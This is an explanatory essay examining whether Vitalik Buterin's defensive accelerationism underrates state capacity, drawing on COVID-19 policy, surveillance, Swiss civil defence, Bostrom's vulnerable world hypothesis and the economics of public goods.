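# Does Defensive Accelerationism Underrate State Capacity and Public Provision?

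## What defensive accelerationism proposes and what its critics mean by state capacity

Defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, is a program for speeding up technologies that favor defense over attack and spread power instead of concentrating it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, set it out in November 2023. Its projects include fast vaccines, clean indoor air, secure computers and tools for sorting true claims from false ones. Most readers will want these things, but there is a dispute over who pays for them, makes them and keeps them running. Buterin wants protection that doesn't require giving more power to governments or other central bodies. Critics reply that competent governments support most of the large protective systems people already rely on, and that a program that sees those governments mainly as a danger will provide too little protection.

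### An answer to Andreessen

In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a "techno-optimist manifesto", which defended markets and technological growth with few reservations. It suited the mood of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement of technologists who wanted faster progress and who, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, counted the field of AI safety among their chief adversaries. A month later Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, shared much of the enthusiasm but denied that speed was enough. Buterin argued that some technologies make the world safer far more reliably than others, and that people have to choose them deliberately because the pursuit of profit won't select them. Defensive accelerationism (d/acc) left room for government action from the start. Buterin credited the ozone layer's recovery to countries agreeing to the Montreal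 Protocol, and better solar panels to research that companies and governments funded because of worry about the climate.

The "d" stands for defense, decentralization, democracy and differential. "Differential" comes from differential technology development, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward in 2002. He proposed holding back dangerous technologies and bringing forward beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. Technological Metamodernism's *d/acc*, a chapter of a serialized book in dialogue form, describes how researchers at Oxford later divided these protective technologies into those that make a dangerous technology safer, such as an electronic lock on a nuclear weapon; those that protect people without changing the threat, such as a vaccine; and those that replace a technology with a less harmful one, such as renewable energy in place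 of fossil fuels.

Bostrom's idea doesn't specify who should be in charge. According to the same chapter, a world government with perfect surveillance could pursue it. Buterin added decentralization and democracy to rule out that version.

### Four fields of defense

Buterin sorts defensive technology into four fields, two physical and two informational. The first, large-scale physical defense, includes missile shields, but he thinks the underrated part is infrastructure that keeps working when other things break. He argues that most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from failed supply chains, not from the blast or radiation. One of his examples is Starlink, the satellite internet service that kept Ukraine connected after the Russian invasion.

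Biological defense is the second field and has the most concrete target. Buterin wants the world to be able to produce open-source vaccines or other preventives locally within a month of a pandemic's start, ideally as a nasal spray that people can give themselves. Better air filtration would slow the spread in the meantime. Balvi, a fund that grew out of an accidental cryptocurrency windfall in 2021, has paid for several vaccine projects and for research on germ-killing ultraviolet light and cheap air testing. It requires grantees to publish their work as open source.

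The two information fields differ in how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. Buterin uses "cyber defense" for cases where agreement is easy, such as someone breaking into a digital wallet. His examples of cyber defense are secure chips in phones, hardened operating systems, and zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets people prove, for example, that they are citizens of a country without revealing which citizen they are. He uses "info defense" for disputes over whether a claim is true, where agreement is harder. Examples include prediction markets and Community Notes, the system on Twitter that attaches a correction to a post when users from across the political spectrum approve of it.

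### The condition about central power

Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, summarized the program as building technologies that tip the balance toward defense without making protection depend on "handing over more power to centralized authorities".

Critics object mostly to that condition. Centralized power means control by one or a few bodies, which others cannot easily check, refuse or replace. A company can have it as well as a government. In November 2026, Buterin (2026) attacked a plan of this kind in *Contra Scott on SURA*. Under the plan, which the writer Scott Alexander wants to keep open, safety-minded AI companies would race ahead of everyone else and then use their lead to make the technology safe. The condition concerns only additional power, so it does not forbid all state action, and the 2025 essay itself supports some regulation of AI, including legal liability for harm.

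Buterin thinks defense and decentralization help each other. Switzerland, for example, can leave a great deal to its cantons and referendums partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. Where attack is easy, he expects a period of war and then rule by the strongest. Technological Metamodernism is sympathetic to this claim but calls it speculative, which seems right. Switzerland's defense also comes from the state, which drafts young men into the army and has for decades required shelter places for residents.

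A story in the 2025 essay illustrates what the critics object to. In 2042, a new virus appears, after wastewater monitoring caught the previous two threats early. Pocket air testers get a software update, and instructions for making a vaccine with equipment found in any modern medical facility are due within weeks. Two months later the outbreak is over. The story includes no ministry, health agency or budget, though somebody must sample the sewage every day, even in years when nothing happens, and somebody must have equipped the medical facilities. Technological Metamodernism tells a similar story, set in Bangkok in 2045, that is more explicit about leaving out public institutions. None of its thousands of air sensors belongs to a government or a corporation, and the vaccine design comes from a loose network of researchers instead of the World Health Organization.

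### What state capacity is

State capacity is a government's ability to tax, administer, enforce, gather information, deliver services and otherwise carry out its decisions. Suppose a health ministry decides that everyone over seventy should have a new vaccine by the end of winter. To carry this out, the ministry has to know who those people are and where they live. It also needs money that arrives on time, staff or contractors who turn up, working freezers, and a way to notice when a district falls behind.

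State capacity is different from the size or scope of a state. Size is how much a government spends or how many people it employs. A government can spend a fortune on pensions, which mostly takes a working payment system, and still be very bad at running a vaccination campaign. Scope is how many tasks a government takes on. A state that sets the price of bread and licenses hairdressers has wide scope but may do both jobs badly. The economist Tyler Cowen drew on this difference in a 2020 blog post about what he called "state capacity libertarianism". He wanted a strong state because he thought markets need one, and he distinguished a strong state from a very large or tyrannical one.

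That leaves freedom from checks, where the disagreement with d/acc becomes serious. In the 1980s the sociologist Michael Mann distinguished two kinds of state power. Infrastructural power is a state's ability to get things done through society, such as collecting income tax through every employer's payroll. Despotic power is the rulers' ability to act without society's consent, as when an emperor orders a subject's execution on a whim. A state can have plenty of one and little of the other. Buterin quotes a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away", which fits Mann's scheme fairly well because the emperor answers to nobody but can't reach the village.

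Critics who ask for more state capacity want infrastructural power, whereas Buterin mostly fears despotic power. The two are hard to separate completely, so the disagreement is more than a misunderstanding. A register of where people over seventy live helps a health ministry, but it would be just as useful to a secret police. Buterin worries in particular that AI will make surveillance and automation cheap enough for rulers to extend their control to every village. A capable state with strong courts and a free press differs from one without them, but both use much the same machinery, which passes to each new government.

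### Public goods and public provision

In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and from which nobody can easily exclude people who don't pay. Whether a vaccine is a public good depends on whether one means the recipe, the dose or the lower risk of infection. A published recipe comes close, since any number of laboratories can follow it at once. A dose is not a public good, because only one person can use it and a clinic can turn away people without money. But when enough people are vaccinated, the disease spreads less, which also benefits people who paid nothing.

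Buterin's 2025 essay defines public goods more loosely, as projects that are valuable to very large groups of people but lack a natural business model. The two definitions overlap a good deal, but Buterin's is broader, because a project can lack a business model for other reasons, such as when the people who need it are too poor to pay.

Public provision is the supply of a good or service that government pays for, buys, mandates or produces itself. A government may do some of these four things well and others badly. Public provision differs from the supply of public goods, because public goods need not come from the state (volunteers write a lot of open-source software) and states supply many things that are not public goods, such as train journeys.

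| Role | With a vaccine | What the government has to be good at |
|---|---|---|
| Paying | A grant covers a laboratory's research or a clinical trial | Picking projects, and noticing when they fail |
| Buying | The health ministry signs a contract for doses, perhaps as an advance purchase, before anyone knows that the vaccine works | Judging suppliers, prices and risks |
| Mandating | A law obliges manufacturers to test the product, or hospital staff to take it | Writing workable rules, inspecting, enforcing |
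| Operating | Public employees run the clinics, or a state factory fills the vials | Hiring, logistics, upkeep |

Regulation is a form of mandating, so mandating is the role that matters most for AI oversight. It is also the role Buterin criticizes most when discussing COVID-19. In his 2023 essay, he blames regulators for delaying tests and vaccines, and hopes for a future in which mandates are unnecessary because protection is built into ordinary life. In his 2025 essay, he argues that compulsory distancing and vaccine mandates caused a political backlash that may last decades. A research grant for an open-source vaccine would seem to raise few of these worries. But paying for research can also carry risks. Buterin points out that several governments funded gain-of-function research, experiments that can make a pathogen spread more easily or do more harm, and that such work may have started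 the pandemic.

The 2023 essay only briefly addresses who should pay for future work. Buterin writes that a "medium amount of funding" could bring about the world of strong biological defense, and that the work would go more smoothly if its results were free to users and protected as public goods, but he doesn't specify there who would provide the money.

### The critics' argument in four premises

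The case that d/acc underrates the state can be laid out as follows.

1. **Protection is largely a public good.** Clean air in a shared building, early warning of an outbreak and a secure piece of widely used software all help people who never paid for them. "Largely" matters, since a mask or a home battery protects mainly its owner. The section on voluntary funding tests this premise.
2. **Voluntary funding supplies too little of it.** Donations, open-source work and schemes such as quadratic funding, which gives extra money to projects with many small donors, would have to fall well short of what protection costs. The same section tests this one.
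3. **Capable states have supplied it.** This is a claim about history, and the sections on COVID-19 vaccines, on public-health systems and on power, water and computer networks test it. The section on AI developers asks whether it carries over to a technology that few governments understand well.
4. **d/acc gives states too small a part.** Two sections bear on this premise. One covers Buterin's reasons for distrusting central power, and the other covers the government roles that his later statements accept.

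The first three premises could be true and the fourth still false if d/acc leaves enough room for the state. The critics also need to show that government would do better where voluntary funding falls short, and one capable state's success in one decade is weak evidence of what a weaker or nastier state would do with the same powers. Both Buterin and his critics need to compare voluntary funding with government provision, recognizing that each is imperfect.

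This version of the argument is a reconstruction. The direct reply to d/acc that comes closest to it is *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen 2023), which the scientist Michael Nielsen published two days after Buterin's essay. Nielsen liked the essay a great deal and argues only for the first two premises: safety and security are often undersupplied public goods, and d/acc doesn't specify how to change the market so that supplying more of them is profitable. The remedies Nielsen mentions, such as a price on carbon or a tax on AI to cover its harms, need a government that can levy them, but not a big public agency that runs things.

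AI safety critics reach the fourth premise by a different argument. Buterin reports their objection in his 2025 essay and calls it the most compelling one he had met. They argue that if human-level AI may be three years away and superintelligence another three after that, there is no time to wait for good technologies to mature, and regulation strong enough to upset powerful people must slow the dangerous ones. More money for vaccines and secure software would not answer this objection, because these critics want a state that can impose mandates. Buterin conceded that his 2023 essay had offered no specific strategy for slowing anything down.

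Technological Metamodernism raises a related doubt about whether d/acc can work beyond small groups of believers. Ethereum's community is committed to decentralization and still has to fight constantly against concentration in its own network. Decentralization looks much harder in the wider world, where billions in profit favor concentration. But one can accept much of the critics' diagnosis without calling for a stronger state. The chapter turns instead to Plurality, a program by Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, and the economist Glen Weyl for using digital tools to help large, divided populations make decisions together.

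The historical material for the third premise comes from writers who were arguing about other things. Mariana Mazzucato's book *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013) credits public agencies with taking the early risks behind the internet, satellite navigation and many new drugs. Samuel Hammond's essay series *AI and Leviathan* (2023) warns that AI could spread new abilities through society faster than government agencies can adapt to them. Both works and Cowen's post predate Buterin's essay, so using them against d/acc is an inference. Mazzucato wants governments to steer innovation toward public goals, while Cowen wants a state strong enough to keep markets growing, and they would probably disagree about which of the four roles a government should take on first.

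## Why defensive accelerationism distrusts centralized power

Buterin's reluctance to give governments more power rests on several claims about what AI does for rulers, what happens when a central authority makes a mistake, what becomes of emergency powers, and whom safety rules don't cover. A reader could accept one of these claims and reject the others. Some of the best evidence comes from events Buterin doesn't discuss.

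### The faraway emperor comes closer

Buterin reads the proverb about the faraway emperor as describing two limits on rulers, distance and attention. An emperor had to rely on local agents, who diluted his intentions, so even a despotic empire had corners where people could live fairly freely and opponents could regroup. Modern transport weakened the limit of distance, which Buterin thinks partly explains the totalitarian empires of the 1940s. He expects AI to remove the limit of attention. In 2023 OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with about 500 employees, and he fears that a political elite of the same size, or a board of five, could use similar tools to oppress a whole country.

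Surveillance used to be very expensive. By 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, employed about 91,000 people full time, roughly one for every 180 inhabitants, and also ran a large network of informants. Cameras and software do some of this work for much less money. In a 2024 interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Buterin described how Russian authorities let a protest happen, identify the participants from camera footage, and knock on their doors days or months later. The European Court of Human Rights considered a similar case in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). Nikolay Glukhin had carried a life-size cardboard figure of an activist on the Moscow metro, and police apparently used facial recognition to identify him from photographs online and then find him. The court ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression.

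Even with surveillance, a ruler needs police who will make arrests and soldiers who will fire, and police and soldiers have sometimes refused. Buterin replies that robot armies would remove this check. That part of the argument is still a forecast, whereas governments already carry out the kind of surveillance it describes.

Nielsen complicates this argument by asking why Apple, which knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about East Germans, doesn't behave like the Stasi. He finds the usual explanations (Apple has no prisons, and customers can leave) unconvincing in many ways. Whatever the explanation, the ability to watch people evidently doesn't determine how the watcher will behave. Buterin also admits that distance had drawbacks, because a ruler too far away to oppress a village couldn't stop the local strongman from robbing it.

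### COVID-19 and mistakes at the center

Buterin wrote in 2025 that "the center is often itself the source of risk" and gave three examples from the pandemic. Some of them are much better supported by evidence than others.

His most serious charge is that government-funded gain-of-function research may have started the pandemic. The US National Institutes of Health funded bat coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology through a grant to the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance. In October 2021 the agency acknowledged that mice infected with an altered virus in one experiment became sicker than those infected with the original, but it said the viruses in that work were too distantly related to the pandemic virus to have turned into it. Michael Worobey and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2022 that the earliest known cases clustered around a Wuhan market that sold live animals, which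 favors a natural origin. The CIA, however, judged in January 2025 that a research-related origin was more likely, though with low confidence. In June 2025 the World Health Organization's advisory group on origins found that most of the available evidence supported an animal origin, but added that China had not shared the data needed to rule out a laboratory accident.

Governments did pay for risky research, but nobody has shown that it started the pandemic, so Buterin is right to say only that it "may" have. If a laboratory did leak the virus, governments failed both as funders and as inspectors. Private funding would have removed only the first failure, because privately funded laboratories also need inspection.

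Buterin's criticism of the World Health Organization (WHO) is better supported. He accuses it of not acknowledging "for years" that COVID-19 is airborne. On March 28, 2020, the WHO posted on social media that the disease was not airborne. It thought the virus traveled mainly in droplets that soon fall to the ground, so it stressed clean hands and keeping a meter apart. In July the physicist Lidia Morawska and the physician Donald Milton published an appeal, backed by 239 scientists, to take airborne spread seriously. Days later the WHO conceded that it couldn't rule out airborne spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. It acknowledged this more plainly in its public guidance at the end of April 2021, but didn't use the word "airborne" there until that December.

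So the substance took about thirteen months and the word twenty-one. "For years" is a slight exaggeration, but the delay was still bad, because people who think a virus falls to the floor will wipe tables and leave the windows shut. In April 2024 the WHO published a report on terminology, developed with several large public-health agencies. It replaced the old division between droplets and aerosols with "infectious respiratory particles" of any size that travel "through the air".

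Yet the WHO is an odd example of too much central power. It can't order a country to do anything, and its error mattered because so many health agencies deferred to it. Japan's government had already begun telling people in March 2020 to avoid closed spaces, crowded places and close contact. Morawska and Milton both worked at public universities. The episode is a good argument for having several competent authorities that are free to contradict each other. It gives much less support to having weak ones. (Slow testing in the United States, which the section on public-health agencies covers, was a failure of a national authority that did have the power to act.)

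Buterin's remaining example is the backlash against compulsory distancing and vaccine mandates. Mandates did increase vaccination in some places. In *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2022, Alexander Karaivanov and colleagues found that weekly first doses rose by more than 66 percent after Canadian provinces announced that they would require proof of vaccination at public venues and nonessential businesses. But in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024, Stephen Rains and Adam Richards reported that US state mandates didn't raise COVID-19 vaccination, and that people in those states later took fewer boosters and flu shots than people in states that had banned such requirements.

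Measles vaccination among American kindergartners also fell, from about 95 percent in the 2019–20 school year to below 93 percent in 2023–24, while exemptions rose. A backlash would produce that pattern, but so would missed appointments and online rumors, and the figures aren't enough to tell these causes apart. Mandates probably increased vaccination quickly in some countries and reduced trust in others. Nobody can check yet whether the anger will last for decades, as Buterin suggests it may.

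### Powers that outlive their purpose

A different worry is that a power that works as intended will later be used for other purposes. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin applied this to proposals for pausing AI. Products just short of dangerous superintelligence could be worth trillions of dollars, so stopping companies and countries from building them would require something close to a global government. Once that existed, he argued, people would fight to control it to pursue goals they already had. Some might use it to ban genetic enhancement, or even to halt economic growth.

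Singapore is a smaller, well-documented case. In 2020 ministers promised to use data from TraceTogether, the national contact-tracing app, only to trace infections. In January 2021 the government told parliament that the police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations, and it emerged that they had already done so in a murder case. Parliament then restricted police access to serious crimes. The promise lasted less than a year, even though Singapore has one of the most capable governments in the world and the app had a decent purpose.

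The pandemic also produced a partial remedy. Apple and Google designed a tracing system in which each phone kept its own record of contacts, so there was no central list for the police to request. The public health service in England and Wales built its app on that design. Chris Wymant and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2021 that the app prevented roughly 300,000 to 600,000 infections in the last three months of 2020. Buterin's supporters and critics should both like this example, because a government agency ran the app and the design limited what the government could do with it.

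Buterin himself gives a counterexample. Nuclear controls rely on intrusive inspections, and he thinks they worked out very well because they stayed confined to nuclear weapons. That was possible because nuclear weapons have what he calls bright lines. Bomb-grade material is rare, hard to make and easy to distinguish from anything an ordinary business needs. He doubts that AI has an equivalent, which seems right, since the same chips can train a dangerous system or recommend films. The claim that others will seize any new power is therefore too strong, but the risk is greatest where nobody can say precisely what the power is for.

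### Armies and "good guys"

Buterin also thinks that governments exempt the people he worries about most. In his view, militaries are the likeliest culprits in a disaster with superintelligent AI, and Buterin expects any safety rule to exempt a government's own military, along with companies that work closely with it, by default. The European Union's AI Act bears him out. It doesn't apply to systems that serve exclusively military, defense or national security purposes. (The dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, which a later section covers, also turned on military uses.)

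Treaties can bind armies, but signing one doesn't guarantee compliance. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous weapons program. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. The treaty had no inspectors who could have found the plant. This history supports Buterin's view that militaries take frightening risks and make mistakes. It is weaker as an argument for decentralization, because a network of volunteers can't inspect a weapons laboratory either, while legislatures, courts and rival states have at least some chance of doing so.

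This objection reflects a broader one to any plan that works only if the right people are in charge. In 2023 Buterin doubted enthusiasm for American military technology because it required betting on the country's future morals as well as its present ones. He applied the same standard to OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had just tried to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and called the board undemocratic and unaccountable. In 2026 Buterin compared the plan that Scott Alexander wants to keep open with a much cruder call for American dominance. He concluded that they differ in tone but are nearly the same, since under both the good guys would build dangerous AI first.

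EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports Buterin's concern that if several laboratories followed such a plan, each could see the others as a threat, leading to an arms race. He also warned that a narrow coalition of executives, policymakers and national authorities could come to govern the technology. His alternative includes oversight across borders, so even his latest argument against concentrated power gives public institutions a role.

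### What the 2023 polls measured

Buterin thinks much of the public shares his distrust. In November 2023 he ran nine polls across three platforms, asking whether people would rather have one body monopolize advanced AI with a ten-year head start or have everybody wait ten years. The monopolist was a company, a government or a multinational body, depending on the poll. Buterin reports that a majority chose the delay in all nine polls, and by at least two to one in seven.

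Buterin acknowledged that his poll samples were small, and Nielsen added that they weren't random. People who follow Buterin tend to be interested in alternatives to state-run currency, so one would expect them to reject central control. Running more polls of the same followers wouldn't remove that bias.

The polls are also limited because they offered only a monopoly or a delay, with no option for, say, several companies under a regulator that answers to a parliament. The delay wouldn't mean a smaller state either, since somebody would have to stop every company and government on Earth from going ahead for ten years, which is the sort of enforcement that Buterin worries about in the interview. A vote for delay therefore shows that people don't want one group to own the technology, but not that they want weak governments.

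A representative survey suggests that Americans have a more mixed attitude, with many wanting the government to regulate AI but doubting that it will do so well. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 58 percent worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far, while 62 percent had little or no confidence that it would regulate AI effectively.

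Expectations like these depend partly on where someone has lived. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, traced his own moderate trust in authority to growing up in Australia, where the government made mistakes but wasn't malevolent. Buterin answered that he was from "Mother Russia". He also pointed out that governments distrust each other, so distrust isn't peculiar to libertarians. Someone who could accept world domination by their own government might feel differently if the government were chosen at random.

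### Switzerland and Zomia

Switzerland is one of two models in Buterin's essays of a society that is both safe and free. Buterin credits its "excellent political strategy" as well as its mountains, but the mountains didn't stop the French army from occupying the country in 1798. When war broke out in 1939, Switzerland mobilized about 430,000 soldiers from a population of a little over four million.

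Conscription is still in the constitution, but it allows a civilian alternative. Since the 1960s, owners of new residential buildings have had to include a shelter or contribute money toward public ones, though in recent years the duty to build has applied only to larger buildings. The Federal Office for Civil Protection counts about 370,000 shelters with around nine million places, enough for nearly the whole population. The state mandates the shelters, inspects them and pays for some of them. Donations seem unlikely to achieve anything similar.

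Switzerland is still a good example of decentralization. Even the presidency rotates every year among seven ministers. The state requires far more of its citizens than most democracies do, but it seeks their consent first. In 2013, voters had the chance to abolish conscription, and 73 percent voted to keep it. This makes Switzerland one of the clearest cases of infrastructural power with little despotic power.

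Zomia, the other model, is the highlands that stretch from Vietnam to northeastern India. The anthropologist James C. Scott described them in *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009). He argues that many hill peoples descended from people who had fled the valley kingdoms to escape taxes, forced labor, conscription and slavery. They moved often and planted root crops that a tax collector couldn't easily find or seize. Living far apart also protected them from the epidemics of the crowded lowlands, so statelessness brought one health benefit.

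But Zomia offered almost no public provision. People who survive by scattering have no hospitals, no vaccination campaigns and nobody who tests the water, and raiders took slaves in the hills too. James C. Scott confined his argument to the period before about 1950, after which roads, telephones and aircraft let states reach the hills. His history therefore supports Buterin's point about distance, but Zomia no longer works as a model because the terrain that protected it can't keep states out. Buterin hopes defensive technology can provide the protection that the mountains once did. It would have to do so without scattering people, since few today would give up hospitals to avoid taxes.

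### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The best-known case for the kind of control Buterin fears is "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who gave d/acc its idea of differential development. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white or gray, meaning beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. As an example, Bostrom asks readers to imagine that twentieth-century physicists had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Out of billions of people, a few would have done it, and others would have followed.

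The hypothesis is that technological development will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". Three things define this condition:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
- No global authority can reliably solve problems that require all countries to cooperate.
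- People's motives vary so widely that some would use a destructive technology even at great cost to themselves.

If the hypothesis is true, safety might require far more preventive policing and global governance. As an example, Bostrom imagined a "freedom tag" that everyone wears and that uploads video and sound for machines to interpret. He did not recommend building it and acknowledged that such a system could entrench a tyranny.

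Buterin quotes the tag as an extreme example of central control and answers that the center may itself be the danger. That is a good objection to the tag, but it doesn't address what to do about a black ball. He came closer to an answer in the 80,000 Hours interview, when Wiblin raised an argument by the cryptographer Wei Dai. Dai argued that AI will speed up research in every field, and that one field where attack beats defense could be enough for catastrophe. Buterin replied that strong defense in some fields can make up for weakness in others. Cannons made castles useless, for example, but it isn't clear that war as a whole favors the attacker more than it did a thousand years ago. He was more worried about the transition than about where technology ends up, and he didn't rule out slowing particular sectors.

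Buterin's castle example doesn't fully support his argument, because people survived the loss of their castles and had centuries to find other defenses, while a black ball, by definition, leaves no time to adapt. His worst-case plague shows how much depends on speed. It kills 45 percent of the people it infects, and each case infects 18 others. He estimates that filtering indoor air could cut that number to nine or fewer. In the simplest model of an epidemic, in which each case infects *R* others when nobody is immune, an outbreak shrinks once the immune share of the population exceeds 1 − 1/*R*. That threshold is about 94 percent for *R* = 18 and about 89 percent for *R* = 9. Halving the spread would give people more time to respond, but without further measures nearly nine in ten would still need a vaccine. Buterin wants villages to be able to print one within days, but vaccinating that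 many people that fast is the sort of task that health ministries handle.

Nielsen says this is his main reservation about d/acc. He calls the black balls "recipes for ruin", technologies that are trivial to make once somebody knows how. The program seems very sensible to him if no such recipes exist. If they do, he considers it a good start that leaves out the main problem, which is how to avoid learning them at all. He doesn't call for mass surveillance, and nobody knows whether such recipes exist. But the possibility is enough to justify some modest powers now, far short of making everyone wear a camera, such as checking who orders dangerous DNA.

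### Strong states and strong societies

All of these arguments are about power that nobody can check. Whether they also count against a capable, accountable government is a separate question. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson address it in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019). They imagine a graph with state power on one axis and society's power on the other. Where the state far outgrows society, the result is despotism. Where society keeps the state weak or does without one, people have little protection from feuds, and rigid customs often govern their lives. Liberty lasts only in a narrow corridor between the two.

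The state and its citizens must both work constantly to stay in the corridor. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. When the state gains new abilities, citizens organize to control it. That control makes them more willing to pay taxes and answer the state's questions, which lets it do more. If that is right, checks on a government can make it stronger over time. Switzerland fits this pattern well. But the theory is easier to apply to the past than to the future, since nobody has a reliable way to measure how close a country is to the edge of the corridor.

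In these terms, Buterin's fear is that AI will push the state forward faster than society can follow. When Cowen set out state capacity libertarianism, he similarly warned that rapid increases in state capacity could be very dangerous, as in Germany and Japan before the Second World War. His example of a strong state without tyranny was Denmark. He thought its government was too large, but it is still among the freest and safest countries in the world. He also blamed many American failures on a state that couldn't do its job. A libertarian can evidently share much of Buterin's outlook and still want a more capable government.

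Weakness doesn't make a government less coercive, either. During an epidemic, a government that can't find out who is infected may have to lock everyone down. South Korea avoided a nationwide lockdown in 2020 partly because it could trace contacts quickly. It did this using card payments and phone locations, under powers that parliament had expanded after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus. Reasonable people can disagree about whether avoiding a lockdown justified that much surveillance, but a state that couldn't trace contacts wouldn't have had the choice.

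The part of Buterin's case that survives is a strong argument for putting conditions on new state powers. These powers should have narrow purposes, expiry dates, courts that can block them and, where possible, designs like the tracing app's that leave little to abuse. These conditions can fail. Acemoglu and Robinson describe how Weimar Germany fell out of the corridor, and whoever takes over a state also takes over its registers. That is a good reason to prefer tools without a central database whenever they work about as well.

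Some tasks have no such version, as Buterin found when he helped design Gitcoin, a grants program for open-source software. He proposed letting donors pay to take money away from projects they considered harmful, but he says "lots of people hated it". He concluded that decentralized groups find it much harder to respond to harms than to reward good work, and that this is why even very democratic organizations often leave decisions about harms to a central board. Closing an unsafe laboratory and recalling a faulty vaccine are both decisions of this kind.

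## Whether voluntary funding can pay for shared protection

If decentralized groups are better at rewarding good work than at dealing with harms, paying for vaccines and air filters should suit them. Yet in the 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin said the two main criticisms of d/acc he had heard were about money and the risk that advanced AI may arrive before the defenses are ready. On money, he asked whether the word "should" has a place in a world where investors want profits and governments want to spend little and win votes. That worry counts against both sides of the dispute, since it gives no more reason to rely on public budgets than on private ones.

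### A monitor that no household will buy

Suppose a town has 1,000 households, and a machine that checks the sewage for dangerous pathogens costs $10,000. The early warning is worth $50 to each household. Gruber (2024) explained in an MIT lecture that economists add these values together because everyone benefits from the same public good at once. The machine is therefore worth $50,000 to the town, five times its price, but a household that bought it alone would lose $9,950.

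If the households split the bill, each would pay $10 for a monitor worth $50 to it. But the warning also reaches households that don't pay, which creates a free-rider problem. A household's $10 doesn't affect whether the town gets the monitor if enough neighbors contribute without it, or if too few contribute even with it. A selfish household has a reason to pay only if it expects its own $10 to make the difference, which is unlikely in a town of a thousand.

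Voluntary funding may fail to pay for a good monitor, but a town council can buy one with a $10 tax on each household, which leaves every household $40 better off. The council has to know roughly what the warning is worth, though. If households valued it at only $5, the tax would take $10,000 from the town for something worth $5,000, and nobody could refuse to pay.

### Best efforts, weakest efforts and sums

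Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what people contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, added two other possibilities. The amount everyone gets may equal the largest individual contribution (a "best-shot" good) or the smallest (a "weakest-link" good).

Designing a vaccine is close to a best-shot problem. Once one laboratory has published a good design, a worse design from another laboratory adds little. A single funder can therefore pay for the design without anyone else's cooperation, and charities have done so. The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, now called the March of Dimes, raised money from millions of Americans and paid for Jonas Salk's work on a polio vaccine and for a 1954 trial involving about 1.8 million children. The foundation, rather than a government, also committed $9 million to buying doses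 before the results were in.

The charity couldn't do everything. Congress gave states money for vaccination in 1955, and the federal government was responsible for inspecting the vaccine, which it did badly at first. Inspectors missed live virus in doses made by Cutter Laboratories, and the resulting infections paralyzed about 200 people and killed ten.

Containing an outbreak is closer to a weakest-link problem. *The Corona-Pandemic*, a paper on the game theory of COVID-19, points out that a country that relaxes its controls and lets an outbreak start puts all the others at risk. Donors can help such a country improve its controls, but they can't take its place. Rotary, the international service club, has raised more than $2 billion against polio since the 1980s, and the Gates Foundation has given even more, but Pakistan and Afghanistan still reported wild polio in 2025. Vaccinators have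 to reach nearly every child, including those in districts where armed groups have banned or attacked vaccination teams, and money can't buy safe passage from all of those groups.

Each air filter removes some virus, so half the filters might do roughly half the good. Cleaning the air needs broad participation, but a few holdouts don't ruin it. Owners also get part of the benefit themselves, which gives them some reason to pay. A donor can pay for some filters, but the cost grows with the number of rooms. At $200 each, $100 million would buy 500,000 air purifiers, or fewer than four for every school in the United States, and the filters need replacing.

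Theory predicts that selfishness does the least damage to weakest-link goods, even though one shirker can spoil them. If the town is only as safe as its least careful household, a household that slacks off makes itself less safe too. With a best-shot good, everyone is tempted to wait for somebody else. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this on volunteers in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* and found the least free riding with weakest-link goods and the most with best-shot ones.

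People are strongly tempted to leave vaccine design to others, but one generous contributor is enough. Everyone has a decent reason to cooperate on outbreak control, but it still fails if one country can't do its part. Subjects in laboratory experiments can contribute if they want to, but a health ministry without clinics can't, however much it would like to match its neighbors. State capacity therefore matters most in outbreak control, and a foreign grant builds it slowly at best.

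Governments also free ride on each other. *For the Good of the Globe*, an article on catastrophic biological risks, argues that reducing them benefits every country, apart from special cases such as scarce antibiotics that one state stockpiles. Each government therefore has a reason to let others pay, as the review *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens* notes about pandemic preparedness. No authority can tax all the world's governments the way the town council in the example can tax all 1,000 households. The review suggests treaties, pooled buying and advance purchases as partial remedies, which work only if countries can check what others are doing.

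### Nielsen's question about profit

Buterin's original essay urges developers to build profitable things but to be more selective about which ones. Nielsen replied that this is "largely a values-based argument, trying to address a public goods problem". Developers who share Buterin's values may listen, but they will have to compete with others who don't, so Nielsen asked how to make safety profitable.

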